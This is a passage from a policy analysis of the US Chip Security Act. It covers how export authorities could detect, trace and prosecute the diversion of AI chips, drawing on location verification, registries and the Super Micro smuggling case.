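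The June text would give BIS more sources for a registry than the 2025 drafts would have, because BIS could ask resellers and warehouse operators as well as licence holders. But companies could also comply more easily without identifying chips to BIS, because the text accepts company assurances and no longer requires anyone to report a misplaced chip.

The mechanism requirement also changed between the committee's vote in March 2026 and the June amendment. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required every exported product to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text replaces those words with "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary sends to Congress. A Secretary who recommended only audits and company assurances could therefore argue that the law required nothing more.

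### Progress in Congress

The Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Huizenga had tried to attach it to the previous year's defence bill with a discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but that attempt failed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as a way to keep exported chips from reaching the Chinese military.

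Senate leaders planned to include the Act in a package of amendments to their defence bill, according to *Tech*, a news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) republished in July. The package would also contain the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to limit exports of chipmaking equipment. The technology industry opposed all three. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate's remained stalled.

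*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Politico report of 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed to attach three export-control bills, presumably the same three as in July, to the defence bill. The negotiators expected to publish the defence bill within days, and their version of the Chip Security Act may differ from the June text.

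### The choice left to BIS

If Congress enacts the June wording, BIS could carry it out mainly with aggregate evidence. The Secretary would have to require a mechanism, but company assurances would count as one. The provisions that would give BIS the identities of individual chips, such as the registry, the verification of each product's owner and the reports of failed checks, are all optional, because the text uses "may".

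An assurance that all 10,000 chips are in the right place covers each of them, so it could satisfy the requirement that the mechanism verify whether "the product" has been diverted, even though that wording sounds like a check on each chip. BIS could therefore accept a total when no chips are missing and require identities only when the total falls short.

BIS could also apply both readings, because the bill allows requirements to vary by region and by company. It might accept periodic assurances from large American cloud companies and require small resellers in Malaysia to register every chip. That would save inspectors' time and focus chip-by-chip identification where ownership is hardest to follow. It would also treat foreign companies less favourably than their American competitors, and the foreign companies would probably object.

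Rehman, who has no legal background, raises a practical problem with the lighter options. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and a company that knows when auditors are coming can remove incriminating equipment first. A company with missing chips could also use the warning to borrow replacements, so BIS would need either surprise visits or a list of the company's own chips to compare with what the auditors found.

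The timetable also favours simple methods at first. The initial requirement can use only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, and AI chips do not yet have the software for anonymous credentials. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the Secretary would have to send recommendations to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue final ones by the end of the year.

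The Secretary would have two years from enactment to assess more advanced mechanisms, and could make them compulsory up to two years after that. At this stage, the bill tells the Secretary to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. Rehman thinks the deadlines are far too long and wants supporters to press the Commerce Department to move faster. On the slowest schedule, anonymous credentials might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

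## Detecting that chips are missing

Before BIS can investigate the Malaysian company, it has to find out that 500 of the company's 10,000 chips are gone. A count can reveal that without identifying any chip. Suppose the company has to prove every three months that 10,000 distinct licensed chips are in Malaysia. After the sale it can't, and BIS can send an inspector to find out why. A company that still has all its chips passes each time without handing over a list of them, so BIS would need identities only where the count is too low.

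This is a good argument for aggregate evidence if BIS first needs to learn that something is wrong, a count reliably reveals it, and somebody follows up on a shortfall.

### What BIS can do with a shortfall

Analysts who have studied location checks expect them to serve much the same purpose as a count. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that they would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. Mulligan's *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes them as an early signal that would help an understaffed BIS decide where to look. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET report, says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* that nobody can prevent all smuggling and that enforcement aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. Detecting that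 500 chips have left one company serves that aim even if BIS does not know which 500.

Counts could also show the scale of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Mulligan reports an earlier estimate of 100,000 for 2024 alone, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. Researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, and they don't know what share of the total those are. If every licensed chip in Malaysia had to respond under a pseudonym, BIS could subtract the number of responses from the number of chips licensed. For chips that Malaysian buyers bought before they needed a licence, BIS would have to use the total from exporters' sales records in place of the number licensed.

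Legal transfers make a count harder to interpret. If the company sells 500 chips to an approved buyer in Singapore and the paperwork is late, the count falls by 500, just as it would after smuggling. CSET recommends that a single body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know each chip's intended location even after several resales, which would require a record identifying every chip. BIS could do without that record if sellers promptly reported the size of each sale and the chips received new credentials for the buyer's group, though the issuer of those credentials would still have to recognise the chips.

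BIS could send an inspector to a company that was 500 chips short, but it has too few inspectors to visit every honest company that came up a few dozen short. A count is therefore less useful the more often it raises false alarms. Inspectors will also want serial numbers, because a company can stage an inspection with borrowed or dummy chips.

### Sampling and full counts

An inspector can discover that chips are missing without checking all of them. If a share *f* of the fleet is missing, a request for one chip chosen at random finds that chip present with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* requests all find their chips present is about (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about

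1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, the missing share *f* is 0.05, and 59 requests give the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 100 are missing, *f* is 0.01, and the inspector needs about 300 requests for the same chance. Dividing three by *f* gives a good estimate of the number needed. The size of the fleet hardly matters, since 59 requests would also be enough for a fleet of 100,000 that had lost 5,000.

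Small losses are much harder to find this way. If ten chips were missing, the inspector would have to ask for about 2,600, and for a single missing chip 9,500. (The formula overstates these last two numbers because it ignores the fact that an inspector never asks for the same chip twice.)

The inspector also has to choose which 59 chips to check, because the company would otherwise produce 59 of the 9,500 it still had. This requires a list of all 10,000 serial numbers to draw from. The inspector also has to request the chips at short notice so that the company can't retrieve missing ones first.

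A full count with pseudonyms requires only the expected total, not a list of individual chips. With no allowance for broken chips, it would reveal one missing chip as clearly as 500. But every chip has to take part, using software that AI chips do not yet have, whereas an inspector can sample serial numbers today. Sampling makes most sense when each check takes human effort. Querying all 10,000 chips over a network takes little more effort than querying 59.

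During a visit, the inspector could also pick random positions from the floor plan, such as the third server in rack 40, and ask the chips there for anonymous attestations. If the company had filled 500 slots with dummies, checking 59 random slots would expose it with 95% probability without anyone reading a serial number, provided that the credentials belonged to the company's own licence group.

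### Recalling chips at random

Avellar and Grunewald propose a version of sampling that doesn't require inspectors to travel. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the company 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, using an established carrier. Staff there would check the chips against export records and then return the chips. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation or an on-site audit.

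The scheme needs a registry of chips and owners, secure storage at embassies, and staff who can spot a replica or a label moved from another chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the scheme at first to a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They expect little disruption, because data centres already replace failed chips routinely. That seems optimistic for the Malaysian company, which replaces about 45 chips a year. BIS would have to recall 59 chips in a single check to have a 95% chance of discovering the sale. If it instead recalled ten a month, it would have a 40% chance of discovering the sale in the first month and a 95% chance within six. At a company with 100,000 chips, 59 requests would be a small addition to about 450 replacements a year.

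Avellar and Grunewald rate recalls as highly effective, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The 48-hour deadline is one possible weakness. Only about three of 59 randomly chosen chips would be among those the company had sold, and a cooperative buyer in southern China might manage to fly three chips back in time.

### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification times a chip's signed replies to trusted servers at known places, called landmarks. If a reply reaches a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds of the question, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way on average, so at fibre speed the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. That rules out China, which is farther away. A reply after 20 milliseconds means the chip could be up to about 2,000 kilometres away, which is far enough to reach the Chinese island of Hainan.

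*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also considers a more conservative calculation that uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because a radio link could be faster than fibre. The 10-millisecond reply then places the chip within 1,500 kilometres, whatever technology carries the signal.

Honest chips have trouble answering quickly enough to give a useful limit on their distance, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS gives the example of a message that travelled 11,050 kilometres from Moscow to New York, though the cities are only about 7,500 kilometres apart. It suspects that chips near a landmark could fail the strict test more than half the time unless engineers adjusted for local network conditions.

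An unsigned implementation note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes ways to reduce these errors. Each landmark would time about 20 replies and use the fastest, since congestion only adds time. The system would flag a chip only if its readings stayed suspicious over hours or days.

Readings from several landmarks narrow down the area where a chip could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used 167 landmarks to place one Nvidia chip, a V100, within 270 kilometres of its declared site and a newer B200 within 44 kilometres. The V100 test also rejected all 11 decoys. Singapore is only about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so an error much larger than 270 kilometres could hide a move between them. Companies can also manipulate the delays, either by slowing the replies until the chip could be almost anywhere or by using private fibre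 that is faster than public routes.

IAPS separates the location check into working out the position and proving cryptographically who answered. The landmark can time a reply without knowing which chip sent it. The proof is meant to stop a computer in Kuala Lumpur from answering for a chip in Shenzhen, and an anonymous credential could do that by showing that some chip in the licensed group had replied. A pseudonym would stop one chip in Kuala Lumpur from answering for 500 others. The inspector needs to know which chip replied only if chips in the same group have different permitted locations, which a single-country licence avoids.

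An anonymous reply would also have to be fast, because every millisecond the chip spends calculating adds 100 kilometres to how far away it could be. The chip can do most of the calculation in advance. In Schnorr's protocol, for example, it can calculate *b*^*r* before the inspector's number arrives, which leaves only a short subtraction and multiplication.

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the chip software at under $1 million and the cost of the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark estimate corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The high end of that estimate is less than 3% of the $450 million that BIS requested for fiscal 2027. The H100 demonstration used rented Google servers, so the landmarks might not require new equipment.

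Feldgoise told Tavenner that the CSET team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. The result depends on the costs and smuggling patterns in the model, and CSET still recommends physical inspections to follow up leads.

### Chips that are offline, in transit or broken

A chip can respond only if it has power and a network connection, and even in a well-run data centre some chips do not. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia chips, whose servers were available 99.5% of the time. If the Malaysian company did as well with 1,250 servers of eight chips each, about six servers would be down at any moment, leaving about 50 chips unable to respond. One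 fault in the study took a server down for 23 hours, and eight outages affected the whole system, including one after a tornado.

An inspector who counted chips at a single moment would find some missing even at an honest company. Leaving the count open for a week would solve most of this problem, and the pseudonyms would still prevent double counting.

Spare chips are harder to assess. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with failures, so the company could plausibly say that its 500 silent chips were spares in a storeroom. The inspector could ask the company to plug them in before the count closed.

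Some data centres keep their chips off the internet permanently for security, so an auditor would have to run the count on site. For chips that are legitimately offline, the unsigned note proposes a duty to report any resale or decommissioning. IAPS treats a chip that stops reporting as a warning sign in itself. If BIS used a new base name for every inspection, it would see only that the total had fallen. If it kept one base name for a year, it would see that a particular code from March was missing in June, still without learning the chip's serial number.

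Chips in transit cannot respond to queries, and this is when many of them disappear. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China, after which the shell company vanishes.

A deadline would help BIS notice missing chips without identifying each one. If licensed chips had to respond within, say, 60 days of delivery, a shell company that had sold all of its chips would have a count of zero. By then, however, the chips could have been in China for weeks.

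A company might try to hide sales by claiming that the missing chips had broken. Avellar and Grunewald's replacement rate of 0.45% a year comes from the same Illinois supercomputer. At that rate, if spares took a month to arrive, only about four of the Malaysian company's chips would be awaiting replacement at any one time.

False failure reports are harder to spot, because the number of real failures varies by chance. A fleet that averages 45 a year will usually have between about 32 and 58, so a company with 45 real failures could report another 13 working chips as failed and sell them without attracting attention. That loss is small compared with the shipments of up to 10,000 chips that Grunewald described to Transformer.

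However, nobody knows the normal failure rate precisely. Avellar and Grunewald's figure covers 1,056 chips, so a rate of 0.45% means only about five replacements a year. Cui and colleagues also found that the supercomputer's A100s ran at about half their capacity on average and its newer H100s at about a fifth. A company that ran its chips constantly might claim that twice as many failed, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise. The company could then sell 45 chips a year and report them as failed.

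Anonymous evidence cannot show whether a missing chip failed or was sold, because the count drops by one either way. A failed chip cannot sign a message to show that it belonged to the fleet, so somebody has to match its label to the records, which identifies that chip but not the others. If the company had to hand in every failed chip, it would reveal about 45 serial numbers a year and keep the rest of the 10,000 private.

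Collecting the old chips would also prevent the company from selling damaged ones that still worked. The Illinois staff replaced chips that kept reporting certain memory faults, and some such chips could presumably still be useful to a buyer in China.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced its own chip-monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the tool was generally available at no cost. Fleet Intelligence shows customers where their chips are, monitors the chips' condition and uses cryptography to verify their integrity (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

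Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region would have to join Nvidia's monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. If the Malaysian company rents out its chips, it would presumably have to use the tool too.

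Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the "identity and location" of their products for BIS audits. It therefore lets companies identify each chip, although a company could still use its own records to prepare a total for BIS. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites to check on delivered chips.

Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country chips were in but, according to Newsroom America, would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent diversion. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is also developing delay-based checks that use its own servers as landmarks, starting with its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. CSET would prefer that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks, because a chip designer has a commercial interest in the results.

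The industry has disputed whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that real-time tracking would not work at scale. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for so many customers supports his account.

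Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped customers obtain export approval. However, the November requirement applies only to companies that run chips in data centres, so shell companies that import chips just to resell them have no reason to install the software.

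## Tracing diverted chips to the people who moved them

When a count comes up 500 chips short and an inspector confirms that the chips are gone, BIS still doesn't know who bought them, who shipped them or whether the same people are supplying other buyers. BIS could not learn this by counting the Malaysian company's remaining chips more carefully.

The strongest argument for per-chip identity is that officials need it to trace diverted chips. To stop diversion, they have to find the route the chips took and the people who run it. Investigators rebuild a route by matching a chip found in the wrong place to the sale it came from, which they can do only if the chip has an identifier.

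Officials may not always have to find the people who moved the chips. If the Malaysian company can't account for its chips, BIS can refuse its next licence and tell sellers to stop supplying it. That is a serious threat to an established company that has customers and needs more chips next year. It means little to a shell company, because the brokers who set it up to import servers can abandon it and register another. BIS could block such companies one after another and never reach the brokers, so the argument that officials must find the people holds for organised smuggling.

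The 2026 criminal case involving replica servers is a good test of the claims about matching chips to sales, which are harder to assess in the abstract.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the Californian server builder Super Micro with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment. Yih-Shyan Liaw, known as Wally, co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

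Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the case, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's summary does not state how much of this reached China overall, only that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025. New export restrictions were due to start on 13 May. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, quotes a message that Liaw allegedly sent to a Company-1 executive in January 2025: "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

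Super Micro had used a similar route before, on a much smaller scale. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and it paid about $455,000 in total to three government departments. Prosecutors did not charge Liaw in that case.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang then allegedly worked to have the holds removed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

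Super Micro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. Before the audit, Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes, which Sun thought would take about 100 people. They used some of the replicas again in December, when BIS sent its own inspector. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the inspector as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

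Press reports say the August audit covered 2,107 servers, but that number may not be an auditor's own count. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* attributes it to Super Micro's compliance team. Gerut traces it to a message in which Sun told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Gerut also reports that Super Micro's compliance employee was off site during the audit, being entertained at Company-1's expense. The Justice Department's summary refers only to "thousands" of replicas. It seems safest to treat 2,107 as the number of units displayed, without assuming that all were replicas.

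Sun at first pleaded not guilty. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, and that his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

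Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive described the company as a victim of schemes that deceived federal officials and its own compliance team (*A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, 2026).

Liaw's trial date has moved at least once. Tom's Hardware reported that the judge first chose 2 November 2026. In June, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported a delay to March 2027, because the company's response to a grand jury subpoena might produce documents that would help Liaw's defence. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, which may be a new trial date or only a hearing.

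### What each kind of evidence would have shown

The stickers were useful to the smugglers because nothing tied a printed serial number to a working chip. Even an anonymous count based on device keys would have exposed the replicas, because replicas cannot sign. The auditors would not have needed to test every machine. If all the boxes held replicas, plugging in any one of them would have shown it. If half the boxes held real servers, a random sample of five would have had a 97% chance of including at least one replica.

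Signatures would also have made a friendly auditor less useful to the smugglers. The auditor could still have agreed to test only the boxes Sun picked, but could not have forged a missing chip's signature. If the results had gone straight to BIS, Liaw and Chang would have had less opportunity to explain them away inside Super Micro.

Company-1 might have tried to pass the audit with real chips. Its alleged partners worked for a company that builds servers, and could perhaps have borrowed unsold ones for the day. The auditors would have needed credentials limited to Company-1's purchases to catch this, and a location check in case the servers in China responded remotely.

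A full count would have been difficult in a warehouse. If each of the 2,107 servers should have held eight chips, the auditors would have needed to power almost 17,000 chips to count them, and few warehouses could supply that much electricity. But a deadline for newly delivered chips to respond would have made Company-1 account for any that didn't. It claimed to be buying the servers for its own use, so it would have had to explain why so many were still in boxes.

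Signatures that identified each chip would have given the auditors much the same result in August, since replicas cannot produce those either. They would have been more useful if one of the real servers had later turned up in China. Investigators could then have traced it in four steps:

1. A chip in the server signs a random number with its device key, and Nvidia's certificate confirms which chip it is.
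2. Nvidia's sales records show that it sold that chip to Super Micro.
3. Super Micro's assembly records show which server it put the chip in.
4. The invoice for that server names Company-1 as the buyer.

Removing labels with a hair dryer would not have helped the smugglers here, because the key is inside the chip. But the trace depends on Super Micro having recorded which chips went into which server. Otherwise, investigators could use Nvidia's files to trace the chips only as far as Super Micro, which has many customers.

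With an anonymous count instead of this trace, BIS would have learned that Company-1 was missing servers, but not that the server in China was one of them. If three companies in the region had failed their counts, those results would not have shown which one supplied the server.

A single match would not prove that Company-1 was a smuggler, because it might have sold the server honestly to a neighbour who smuggled it, or thieves might have taken it. Several matches would be much stronger evidence. Suppose Company-1 had bought 5% of the chips sold in the region, and officials recovered one chip in each of ten unrelated seizures. If every chip sold in the region were equally likely to be smuggled, the chance that five or more of the ten came from Company-1 would be less than one in 10,000. BIS can do this calculation only if it can link each recovered chip to a buyer.

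### Matching without a serial number

Prosecutors may have built the Super Micro case without recovering any chips in China. The Justice Department's summary mentions no recovered chips. It describes purchase orders, false documents, the warehouse video and encrypted messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Company-1's payments passed through banks in New York.

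More records may follow. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had asked Super Micro for documents about its customers, including the customer in the indictment. The grand jury wanted documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment.

Investigators can therefore start with the people and work out where the chips went, the reverse of the order assumed in the argument for per-chip identity. This worked here because American courts could reach much of the evidence. Super Micro has its headquarters in California, where agents also arrested Liaw and Sun, and the money moved through New York. If a reseller in Malaysia sold chips to a broker in Hong Kong and no American took part, US prosecutors would have far fewer records to demand, and a recovered chip might be their best lead.

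Even then, they might not need its individual number. If an informant reported that a data centre in Shenzhen had installed 512 B200s in February 2025, BIS could search exporters' records for orders of about that size in the preceding weeks, and might find only two or three. (In one of the messages that Gerut quotes, Liaw allegedly offered to ship Company-1 "all your 512 x B200 by Feb".) This would not work for a single H200 in a seized parcel, which could have come from almost any order that included H200s.

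A code shared by every chip on a licence would identify the buyer of that loose H200 as well as a unique number would, so a match does not always require per-chip identity. Anonymous credentials could provide such a code if the issuer enrolled each licence's chips as a separate group. The seized chip would prove that it belonged to, say, the Malaysian company's group, and BIS would know whom to question without learning which of the 10,000 chips it had found.

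However, the smugglers would probably find a credential easier to remove than a device key. The maker builds the device key into the hardware, but a chip obtains its credential after manufacture, and someone who controls the chip might be able to delete the secret behind it.

A unique number can also reveal more than the buyer's name. If the Malaysian company had reported the chip as broken in March, its number would expose the false report. The number could also show whether the chip was in the company's first delivery or its last, which might help investigators work out which warehouse or shipping firm had handled it. A code that the chip shares with 9,999 others could not show either of these things.

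Tracing a diverted chip does not require BIS to collect identities during routine inspections. Once investigators have a working chip, they can have it sign with its device key, even if BIS has always counted that company's chips anonymously. They then need a list of which chips went to which buyer, which a seller or registry could have kept without BIS ever consulting it for the other 9,999 chips.

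### What a registry adds

Nvidia, the server builders and the distributors probably already have parts of the list in their files. Investigators may have to demand records from each company in turn, and each demand takes time and may warn someone. A registry would combine the records, so one search could find a chip's last known holder. If investigators traced a seized server to Company-1, BIS could also use the registry to list every other chip that Company-1 had bought and ask where each one was.

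Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, assessed a chip registry scheme ahead of the 2024 US election. It expected the United States to get chips into a registry fairly easily, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips and the government would need to work with only two or three companies. It pointed to the arms export rules as a precedent for American organisations that transfer chips. It predicted an immediate fall in smuggling if the policy applied worldwide, but its summary doesn't estimate the size of the fall.

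Convergence Analysis did not expect the government to require new security features on the chips because it considered such features difficult to build and probably easy to bypass. Without them, a registry would have to rely on the numbers that companies report. In the Super Micro case, the replicas would have matched such a registry if their stickers carried the right numbers. Device keys would prevent such false matches.

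### Resales, old entries and foreign governments

A registry is most reliable for the first sale, because after that it depends on each seller reporting the next buyer. If sellers report nine resales out of ten, the entry for a chip resold three times would be correct only about 73% of the time. Even honest companies forget to report sales, go bankrupt or merge, so a registry that nobody checks against the machines would list more and more former owners as current ones.

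Smugglers would stop reporting once the chips left the permitted route, or would report a sale to a shell company that no longer existed. In the Super Micro case, a registry would presumably have listed Company-1 as the end user, because the false documents named it. Those entries would have been wrong as soon as the servers left for China.

An out-of-date entry can still be useful because it shows which company has to account for the chip. If the registry required both the buyer and the seller to confirm each sale, a company could not clear its record by naming an uninvolved company as the buyer. It could still name an accomplice, but that would give investigators another company to examine.

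Resales between two foreign companies are the largest gap in tracing. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for an American rule requiring foreign companies to report chip transfers between themselves. It suggested expanding the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States controls some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers, including suppliers of future AI chips. Convergence Analysis warned that allies would probably see this as American overreach and surveillance.

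The threat would give a data centre that wants Nvidia's next chips a good reason to report a sale, but it wouldn't do the same for a shell company created for a few shipments. The Chip Security Act's registry clause would help establish a duty to report in American law, but BIS would still find that duty hard to enforce against a small reseller with no business in the United States.

Foreign governments therefore decide how far a trace can go. Even when investigators know who they are looking for, as with Chang, they may be unable to bring that person to court.

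Cooperation can also work well, because local prosecutors have powers that American prosecutors lack. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 over a separate set of 130 servers. The prosecutors say 74 of them entered China.

### Chips that Chinese-owned firms buy or rent lawfully

Both kinds of evidence assume that a chip has gone somewhere it should not have, but a Chinese-owned company can obtain advanced chips without that happening. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States that hold Nvidia chips. Some of these companies later leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

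A sale inside the United States is not ordinarily an export, so the seller does not usually need an export licence, even if the buyer has a Chinese owner. If the buyer keeps the chips in Texas, there may be no violation for a count or a registry to reveal. The count would show every chip in a permitted country, and the registry would list the correct owner and address for each one.

A later sale to Southeast Asia is an export, and a registry might help BIS notice it. But before 19 November 2026, a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent could often have bought the chips without a licence. Although the registry would show that a Chinese-owned company had sold the chips, BIS would still have to establish that the sale broke a rule.

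Leasing is harder to detect because the chips need not move or change owner. Suppose the Malaysian company rents 700 of its H200s over the internet to a company in Beijing, just under the roughly 760 at which the November rule requires a licence. The Malaysian company still has 10,000 chips in the right building. Each chip can sign with its own key and has a correct registry entry.

The company in Beijing could rent another 700 chips from each of four unrelated data centres, for a total of 3,500. Each site could remain below the threshold as long as the sites did not share work as a single system. BIS could detect the arrangement only by comparing the customers of all five data centres, and the company could make this harder by renting through a different subsidiary or front company at each one.

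BIS would need contracts, payment records and ownership information for each customer to find out who was behind the rentals. Chip identities could help it check that the chips on an invoice existed. But a registry of every chip's current user would soon be out of date, because cloud companies move work between chips so often, and the listed customer might still be a front company.

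## Proving an export violation in court

If BIS concludes that the Malaysian company sold 500 chips to a buyer in China, it can fine the company, refuse its next licence or ask the Justice Department to prosecute. Prosecutors need far more proof to win a conviction than BIS needs to refuse a licence. In the AI chip cases so far, they have relied mostly on written messages, signed documents and payments, rather than on evidence of exactly which chips went to China.

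### What a conviction, a fine and a refusal require

All three responses rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations BIS issues under it. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement in a Houston smuggling case, quotes the Act's main prohibitions. No one may violate the rules or a licence, attempt or conspire to do so, or "refrain from engaging in any conduct required by" them. A company that fails to do something its licence requires is therefore breaking the law, just as it would be if it shipped chips without a licence.

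| | Criminal conviction | Civil penalty | Licensing decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty or accepts trial by a judge | An administrative law judge, whose decision the head of BIS reviews | BIS, with other departments |
| What they must find | A violation, attempt or conspiracy, committed wilfully | A violation, usually whatever the intent | An unacceptable risk |
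| How sure they must be | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not | No fixed standard |
| Who has to persuade them | Prosecutors | BIS | In practice, the applicant |
| Most severe result | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation | About $374,000 or twice the transaction's value, and a ban on dealing in US exports | No licence |

Wilfulness is usually the hardest part of a criminal case to prove. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that people act wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they do not know which law it breaks. Courts have applied the same standard to export offences. Prosecutors must also prove that the goods were controlled, that their destination required a licence and that nobody had obtained one.

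BIS can impose a fine without proving any of that knowledge, as a federal appeals court confirmed under an earlier export law in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). A few charges in the regulations do require it. If the Malaysian company sent 500 chips to the wrong country by mistake, it could still owe a penalty. BIS would only have to show that the shipment probably happened and broke a rule.

BIS can refuse a licence without showing that anyone has broken a rule. Its regulations also let it revoke or suspend an existing licence without notice. A refused applicant can respond and appeal within BIS, but the Act rules out most court review.

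### Messages, false papers and payments

The Thailand case shows that prosecutors may need little evidence from the chips themselves, because no chips left the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company, and 600 of them contained controlled chips. English allegedly signed a certification that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million towards the order. The chips' manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers, also fell through.

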